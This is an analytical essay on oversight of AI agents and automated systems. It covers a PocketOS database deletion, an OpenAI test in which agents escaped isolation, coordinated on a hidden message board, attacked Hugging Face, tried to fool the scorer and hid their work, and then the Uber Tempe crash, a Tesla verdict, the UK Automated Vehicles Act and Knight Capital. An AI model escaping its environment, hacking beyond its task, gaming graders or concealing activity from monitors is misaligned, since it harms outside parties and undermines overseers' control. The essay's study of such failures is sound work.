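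If operators had to know an agent's full reach, they would need to spend many hours checking it. *Pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete* describes a two-person business whose owner began, after the deletion, to review what its five agents could destroy. If each agent can read ten different keys, and it takes 15 minutes to establish what a key permits, the review would take twelve and a half hours. The firm would have to repeat part of it whenever it added a key or a supplier changed its rules. The details are also easy to get wrong. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, indicates that even after Railway's changes, customers can recover a deleted volume for 48 hours but apparently not one they have wiped.

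There are some facts the firm could not find out, however long it spent. LMG Security, a consultancy, argues that customers cannot fully audit an AI vendor's safety claims and can rely only on the controls they own. If firms had to know everything an agent might do, small firms could comply only by not using agents.

A more reasonable requirement is to know the limits of an agent's reach wherever it could seriously and permanently harm other people. A firm can often set those limits without studying every key, by running the agent on a separate machine that holds only staging credentials. If the firm can't find out what a key permits, it can assume the key permits everything and keep it away from the agent. The firm would have to pay for the separate machine, and the agent could no longer fix problems that require access to production.

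Separate backups limit the damage if the firm gets this wrong. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev published details of a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, the online course site he founded. A Claude Code agent had deleted the site's production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, and he got the data back within a day. Chandler reports that none of the precautions Grigorev then took involved changing the agent. Grigorev made more backups in more places, tested daily that he could restore them, and turned on protection against deletion. For a firm the size of PocketOS, a daily copy held by another company, under a password the agent cannot read, would cost far less than a complete inventory. It would also have reduced the loss on 24 April from three months of bookings to at most a day's.

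## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and run the environment they worked in, so it was developer, deployer and operator at once. Jer Crane could fairly say that other companies held some of the facts he needed, but OpenAI could not, because nobody was better placed to know what these agents might do or to stop them.

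The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switches off some safeguards in such tests to measure a model's full capabilities, and relies on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. Many agents tried to cheat instead of solving the tasks. They got out of the environment and attacked Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them cheat.

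### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side comes from the same report, which includes a log of events timed to the minute.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents or Hugging Face did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training left one another notes on a shared internal server, and some reached the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this |
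| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Agent activity made the server crash | Responders found that someone had gained administrator powers over it, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
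| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | It did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led responders to start stopping the test |
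| 20 July | | It found that its own agents were the likely attackers and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | It told the public |

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. The victim therefore noticed the attack before the operator did. OpenAI's responders found the connection when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

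The sighting in May came more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting some of the May activity, which came from unrelated work, to the July incident. But the research model that did most of the damage was in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. Acting promptly on the May sighting might therefore have stopped the model from learning some of what it later did.

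In the other incident, OpenAI's agents reportedly accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI reportedly discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed 26 days later, on 6 October. These dates are less firmly established than those for Hugging Face, and the comparison below depends on them.

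| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days, depending on the day in August |
| From discovery to telling the victim | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
| From access to telling the victim | 9 days | 84 days |

If the dates are right, the wait after discovery is harder to excuse than the longer wait before it, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. After discovery, the pace depended on people deciding what to check and whom to tell, not on how fast the agents worked. A few days to confirm the facts would be reasonable, but 40 days would need a good explanation.

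### Delay as a measure of oversight

The time it takes to detect a problem is a useful measure of oversight because it doesn't require anyone to watch every step, but it has to be compared with how long the harm takes. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so nobody could realistically have detected the problem in time to save it. There was more time at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's log, agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the first secrets left Hugging Face's live systems 76 hours later. On 19 July, responders began stopping the test within six hours of the alert. If they had received an alert in the first 70 hours and reacted as quickly, they could have protected those systems. They would have needed to act sooner to protect everyone, because agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another hosting company, on the morning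 of 9 July.

Detection time depends on what counts as detection. If the first alert counts, OpenAI detected trouble on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. A company could then report excellent detection times even if its staff had looked at the alerts and dismissed them. A better measure is the time until somebody with the authority to stop the agents understands what they are doing, though this still leaves out incidents that nobody discovers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Andy Kim raised this concern at a hearing on 30 September, because companies may never report many incidents with agents.

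### More than 70,000 messages and files

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in all.

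One person reading the board at ten seconds an item would need about 194 hours, or nearly five 40-hour weeks. Ten seconds is optimistic because some items were files. At a minute an item, the reading would take almost 1,170 hours.

OpenAI, however, could have divided the reading among several people. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July, and if the agents posted evenly over those seven days, reading at ten seconds an item would take about 28 hours a day, which four people on ordinary shifts could manage. At a minute an item, it would take 21 people. OpenAI could have afforded either, so the size of the board does not by itself prove that human oversight was impossible. The harder problem is that somebody would first have had to find the message board, which nobody had planned for. The readers would also have seen only what the agents told one another, not the reasoning and tool calls of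 all 10,000.

OpenAI also could not count on the agents to alert a human to the hacking. Platformer reports that the investigators' automated search found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered doing so. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* reports that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned scope and went ahead. Telling them to ask when unsure therefore might not have helped.

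Accounts of the agents' aims differ. OpenAI says they were trying to find the answers. Cotra, quoted in Platformer, says most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept it. This effort was unnecessary because the scorer never checked how they had reached their answers. On either account, people at OpenAI would have had trouble predicting the target, but they needed only to foresee that agents built to hack might hack something outside the test.

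### Using AI to watch AI

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Painter's testimony that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter also said that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days.

OpenAI's response to the incident depends heavily on this kind of monitoring. Its agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a second model checks that reasoning and the tool calls for deception, cheating or attempts to bypass security. Before the incident, OpenAI used such monitors mainly on agents that helped its staff write code. It has since extended them to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model has tools.

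OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alerts. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed proof that it was safe to continue.

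OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what these agents had done, and the next incident may look different. The claim is also only about the alert, and OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July that did not prevent the attack.

False alarms could recreate the shortage of attention that the monitor is meant to solve. Suppose it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the items on the message board, the rate at which Anthropic's check wrongly blocked harmless actions in its March tests. That would produce about 280 false alarms in a week, or 40 a day, which would take 20 hours a day to investigate at half an hour each. A large company can staff that for one message board, but monitoring everything 10,000 agents do would produce many more alarms, and tired responders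 might start dismissing them the way programmers dismiss permission prompts.

The monitor also depends on being able to read the agent's reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in a way people could not fully understand. He called training another model to translate such reasoning a "very brittle solution". In the Hugging Face case the agents reasoned openly about their deceptions. They tried to tamper with records of their work, and Painter testified that they spent days on concealment. OpenAI found that these attempts were aimed at the automated graders and did not alter the logs its graders or monitors would see. It found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. More capable agents with a reason to hide from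 monitors might be better at concealment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also testified, expects people to lose touch even with the summaries. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he predicts that humans will become like a board of directors for a company staffed entirely by AI systems, relying on explanations written by AI. This is a forecast, and in July OpenAI's responders could still investigate the logs themselves. But AI monitoring would stop supporting human judgement once nobody could check the monitor's account against anything else.

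### What people must still decide

As with Claude Code's auto mode, people who leave the checking to a model are responsible for that arrangement rather than for each step the agent takes. Similarly, a hotel can rely on smoke alarms instead of posting a guard in every bedroom overnight, but it is to blame if it never tests the alarms or tells the night porter to ignore them.

The decisions that mattered at OpenAI were few and slow enough for people to make. Somebody had to decide whether to run a hacking test with safeguards off, how long each agent could keep trying, and what it could reach if the isolation failed. Somebody also had to decide what would justify stopping the test, who could stop it, and when it was safe to restart. A monitor can supply evidence for these decisions, but people have to decide how much risk to impose on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

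The restart on 7 July is the clearest example. Two days earlier, responders had found that someone else had administrator control of a server in the agents' environment, and they had traced earlier activity on it to ExploitGym. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, reported the main one to the software's maker and resumed testing. Agents were back on the internet by the first minutes of 8 July. Waiting another week to learn how the agents had used the server would have delayed some test results, a minor harm compared with an attack on another company.

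OpenAI did not have all this knowledge in one place. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it in June, but in early July its significance was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. Perhaps nobody there understood enough to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. But the facts were all inside one company, whose leaders could have asked their teams for them or required staff to pass them on. PocketOS, by contrast, could not have ordered Railway to explain its deletion process.

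Blaming whoever was on call on 27 June would be unfair. Responders expect to see signs of hacking in a hacking test, so this alert was unusually easy to explain away. OpenAI has only since begun to write down which behaviour requires escalation and who may decide to stop a test. Without such rules, the on-call staff could easily become a moral crumple zone.

### Impossible to oversee, or badly overseen?

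One could conclude that oversight at this scale is impossible. OpenAI knew more about these models than anyone else and had security staff and monitoring tools, but it still learned of the attack after the victim did. The agents exploited flaws unknown even to the software's maker. They worked through the night and shared what they found, so closing one route did not stop them for long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

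The opposing argument is that OpenAI failed to do things it could have done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws this conclusion from OpenAI's own report. People at the company saw the agents misbehaving in May, June and early July, and the attack followed a decision to restart. A form of monitoring that might have caught the attack was already in use elsewhere in the company.

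OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. The combination may have been unusual, but OpenAI controlled the first two factors. It chose the test, which includes 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow. Responders had seen the third factor, the agents' messages, by 27 June.

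The first argument is right that no team could have followed 10,000 agents closely enough to approve or refuse each step. That does not excuse OpenAI, because people did not need to catch one step among thousands. They had already noticed enough to justify pausing the test, and they let it continue. OpenAI's failure is therefore closer to that of an operator who has already seen the agent delete one folder than to that of the office manager at lunch.

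A future group of agents might leave no warning signs. The company could not then be blamed for missing them, and its responsibility would depend almost entirely on its decision to start the test, which makes that decision more important. Himmelreich's argument that people can decline to use an unpredictable machine is especially strong when the operator has deliberately removed safeguards from one built to break into computers. Declining has a real drawback, since OpenAI runs these tests to learn what protections a model needs before release. A company that cannot detect an escape should at least have independent barriers between the agents and everyone else, as OpenAI now says it is building.

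### What OpenAI accepted and what others asked for

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It shut down the work involving the research model and related models by 23 July, and found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It has since tightened outbound network access, moved risky code into more strongly isolated environments and added separate layers of protection, so that one failed barrier should no longer be enough to let an agent through. These changes limit what agents can reach without relying on a person to review their activity quickly.

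OpenAI has not accepted that it broke the law. Liu reports that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which leaves open whether it was careless.

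Politicians mostly asked for answers. Before the September hearing, its chair, Senator Josh Hawley, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter, as midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley said Altman declined an invitation to the hearing. He argued that companies should pay for the damage their agents do, and lawmakers have since proposed bills on AI agents. A House subcommittee requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

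Those records matter because the outside researchers studied the agents more than they studied the company. METR had said that its review would be brief and would not fully investigate causes, so the review cannot establish why staff let the test continue in June or who approved the restart in July. Much of the blame depends on those two decisions. Arnold and Llerena, two experts from the Institute for Law & AI quoted by Common Dreams, complain that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with expert staff and the power to demand documents and testimony, much like the power investigators have after a plane crash.

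OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators see and publish. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have pressed for the test to stop, but only if they could see the alert and were allowed to raise it beyond the on-call team.

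The Common Dreams article on regulating agents proposes limits on the agents themselves, with stricter controls as an agent gains more powers, such as access to live systems or permission to spend money. This would suit the PocketOS case, where the agent could use a key that gave access to everything. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI had meant to give its agents very little access and they obtained the rest themselves. The rule would have to cover the powers agents could plausibly gain as well as those a company grants.

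Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Speaking only for himself in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences he sees are that these agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when necessary. His comparison is open to dispute, since agents trying to fool a test scorer differ greatly from agents seeking power. But people still decide how capable a system to build before they can reliably tell what it is doing, and his proposal addresses that decision.

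## The Tempe crash and the human supervisor of a self-driving car

In 2018, Uber paid an operator to watch one self-driving car on a road she knew. She had a brake pedal, but the car still killed a pedestrian. Few people who supervise software agents have such a simple job or such direct control, and OpenAI had nobody watching each of its 10,000 agents.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, some way from the nearest crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the software and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between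 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before impact from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Relabelled her several times, as an unknown object or a vehicle | Looking down |
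| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle that was not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labelled her an unknown object, partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when she turned the wheel | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

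### What Uber built the car not to do

The sensors worked, but the software could not predict where Herzberg was going. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It repeatedly calculated that she was standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane, although anyone who had watched her cross one lane would have expected her to continue into the next.

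Uber had not designed the driving system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. But it trained its safety drivers to watch for such pedestrians, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber therefore knew about the danger and had left the driver to handle it.

The one-second pause was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision needed hard braking, the software waited a second to let it check the hazard or the driver take over. It gave the driver no alert when the pause began. If the collision was still avoidable after the pause, the car braked as hard as Uber allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

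The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car would have avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down a great deal.

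### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. Records from the streaming service indicate that a television show played on her account throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the phone. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

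The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid her or reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez had the authority to intervene, and would have had the information and the time if she had been watching. The office manager had neither the information nor the time while she was at lunch. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road.

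It listed several decisions by Uber as contributing factors. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to do her job. She also no longer had a colleague beside her who might have spotted a hazard, and whose presence would have made it awkward to watch television.

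Uber could also have checked on her by watching recordings from the driver-facing camera in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at them, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. More drivers probably broke the rule, since Uber checked infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem.

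The division running the tests had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no safety experience. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. Some of these changes took engineering work, but Uber could at any time have watched the recordings it already had.

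Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash, but Vasquez was the only person to receive a criminal sentence.

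### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, even though they had nothing else to do and knew the double jumps would come. Vasquez was also in her second half hour when the car hit Herzberg, having been on public roads for 39 minutes.

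People also find it hard to supervise a machine that already does the job. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two simulated tasks by hand while catching any faults that an automated system missed in a third task. Participants caught about a third of those faults when the system's reliability stayed the same, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. They did much better when watching for faults was their only task, which supports the NTSB's criticism of Uber for giving the driver a second job.

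Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by the night of the crash. Over the previous 18 months, the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents across all its test sites, and its car hit something in only two of them. A driver could therefore watch the road for weeks without needing to prevent a collision. The NTSB observes that people become worse at detecting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. An agent that makes 186 sensible file changes before a disastrous one puts its operator in the same position.

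About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. With the same reaction time, she would have needed an alert well before the software recognised the emergency, which it did only 1.2 seconds before impact. The software didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, so Uber was relying on her to notice the danger unaided.

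The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", its term for paying too little attention to a system that seldom fails. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Mackworth's participants missed signals while trying to see them, whereas Vasquez had started the show before the car reached a public road. Seventy-three trips may explain why she thought this was safe, but deciding in advance to watch something else is less excusable than letting one's attention drift.

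### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a blamed operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. Early headlines blamed human error, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

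Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Within days, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Elish does not claim that operators are always blamed. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Its operators could not have known about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public.

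Elish wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation, when Vasquez was only suspected of watching a television show. The full findings weaken the case for calling her a moral crumple zone. She could have braked, had trained for this kind of emergency and was breaking a rule she had been taught in her first week. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments, Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg and was not looking.

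But Uber had far more control than Vasquez in the months before the crash. It chose to rely on a lone driver, withheld an early alert, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and knew that some of its drivers used their phones. If Vasquez had obeyed every rule but her mind had wandered at the wrong moment, Herzberg would still have died, and Elish's term "moral crumple zone" would have fitted Vasquez if she had taken the blame. Her phone use gives Vasquez a real share of the responsibility, but it does not reduce Uber's share, because Uber's precautions were inadequate even for an honest lapse.

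Her conviction was therefore not unfair in itself, but it was unfair that she was the only person convicted for a failure to which her employer, Uber, contributed so much. Prosecutors may have had good legal reasons not to charge Uber, since a crime is often harder to prove against a company than against a driver, but those reasons do not determine who deserved blame.

### A jury that divided the fault

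A civil court can hold both the driver and the company responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

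In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed about $243 million: $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee's lapse resembled Vasquez's, although she was a paid monitor and he was a customer. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault even though he had trusted the machine, but it also held the company that sold it to him partly responsible, despite his carelessness. The percentages were a matter of judgment, and another jury might have divided the fault differently.

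The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak by itself, because whether a company deserves punishment depends on how badly it behaved, and it can behave very badly while causing only a third of a crash. The more important dispute is over whether Tesla's conduct was reprehensible at all, which the foundation denies.

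Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the court could still change or erase the division of fault.

### Britain's transfer of responsibility

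The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to settle who is responsible for a crash before one happens. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could control the car while an authorised self-driving feature is driving it. That person is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Every authorised car must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. Insurers pay the civil claims of other road users, as the law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

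The person in the seat keeps several duties, because the immunity covers only the driving.

| Situation | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The authorised company |
| The car asks the person to take over, and they fail to do so in the time allowed | Usually the person |
| The person takes over and then drives carelessly | The person |
| The person is drunk or has no licence | The person |
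| The person sets off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state | The person |
| The person tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to | The person |

The person can know about or control all of these things, and the Act does not require them to catch the software's mistakes. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not fairly return responsibility to them, because the immunity lasts until the car has issued a proper request and the time to respond has run out. How much time people need to respond is therefore crucial, and the government was still asking for evidence on such requests last winter.

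This immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, even in Britain, because the Act authorises a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both depended on such a person. The Act gives companies a reason to build cars that don't need monitoring, but anyone who monitors a car that does, including a safety driver, keeps a driver's ordinary responsibilities.

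The scheme is also largely untested. Many of the Act's provisions were not in force in early 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The government's call for evidence on the detailed rules closed on 5 March, and in September, Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* described full implementation as still to come. The government is aiming for the second half of 2027.

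### From cars to software agents

Uber failed to check on its driver, and a company can make the same mistake with an employee it assigns to supervise an AI agent. The company can test whether the employee is really supervising, for example by planting errors, and can judge whether anyone could do so for a whole shift. If it never checks, it is in a poor position to blame the supervisor alone. Uber also removed the second driver and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, which resembles giving an agent access to live data without a separate backup. In each case, one person's lapse becomes enough to cause the harm.

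Unlike a car, an AI agent can usually wait for a person to respond. A car at 44 mph travels about 65 feet every second while its driver works out what is happening. An agent's request for help can therefore come in time, though the person may still answer it carelessly, as in Anthropic's experiment.

The supervisor of an AI agent also has a harder time recognizing danger than the supervisor of a self-driving car. Vasquez only had to look up to see a woman in the road, and any driver would have known what to do. An operator could have read the command that deleted PocketOS's database without understanding it, so inattention will often be a less convincing explanation for an agent's failure.

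Britain's transfer of responsibility is harder to copy for general AI agents because it depends on a defined task. Everyone broadly agrees on what driving safely and legally means, and the authorities can limit a car to particular places and conditions. Even Uber's test car could drive itself only on routes the company had mapped in advance. A general agent may tidy files in the morning and negotiate with a supplier in the afternoon, using tools its developer has never seen. Elish asks, "How do you certify what is an unbounded system?" Nobody has a good answer for such agents, so a developer that accepted responsibility for everything its agent did would be accepting a risk it could not estimate.

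A narrower agent might suit the British model better. A developer could offer one that only matches invoices to payments, cannot send money and works in a single accounting system. Someone could test that agent against an agreed standard, and the developer could reasonably be responsible for its mistakes within those limits. The customer would keep duties like those of the person in the car, such as not connecting the agent to other systems and responding when it asks for help. Many customers would probably refuse the limits and keep the responsibility, because much of an agent's appeal is that it can do more than this.

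Self-driving cars have no approval process unless someone creates one. Arizona had none for Uber's tests, and the NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight as another factor in the crash. The NTSB recommended that companies apply for permission before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers. Even if nobody can certify a general AI agent, a regulator or cautious customer could require its deployer to plan for inattention too, by explaining in writing what would prevent serious harm if the supervisor was not watching.

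## Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

Financial regulators already require plans of this kind. A trading program sends orders far faster than a person could approve them, so the firm running it has to decide beforehand how to limit the damage if it goes wrong. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had not done this adequately. On 1 August 2012, its software made about four million unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million.

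### How 212 orders became four million trades

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in the order that settled its case against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The company accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to exchanges. SMARS could fill one customer's order by sending out many smaller ones. An old function in the program, Power Peg, worked the same way and used a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

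In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check it.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. The table gives the SEC's figures and what they imply.

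| SEC's figure | What it works out to |
|---|---|
| 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades | About 18,900 trades for each order |
| The trades took about 45 minutes | About 1,480 trades a second |
| Knight traded more than 397 million shares | About 100 shares in each trade |
| Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others | $6.65 billion in all, or about $2.5 million for each second of trading |
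| Knight lost over $460 million | About $10 million for each minute of trading |
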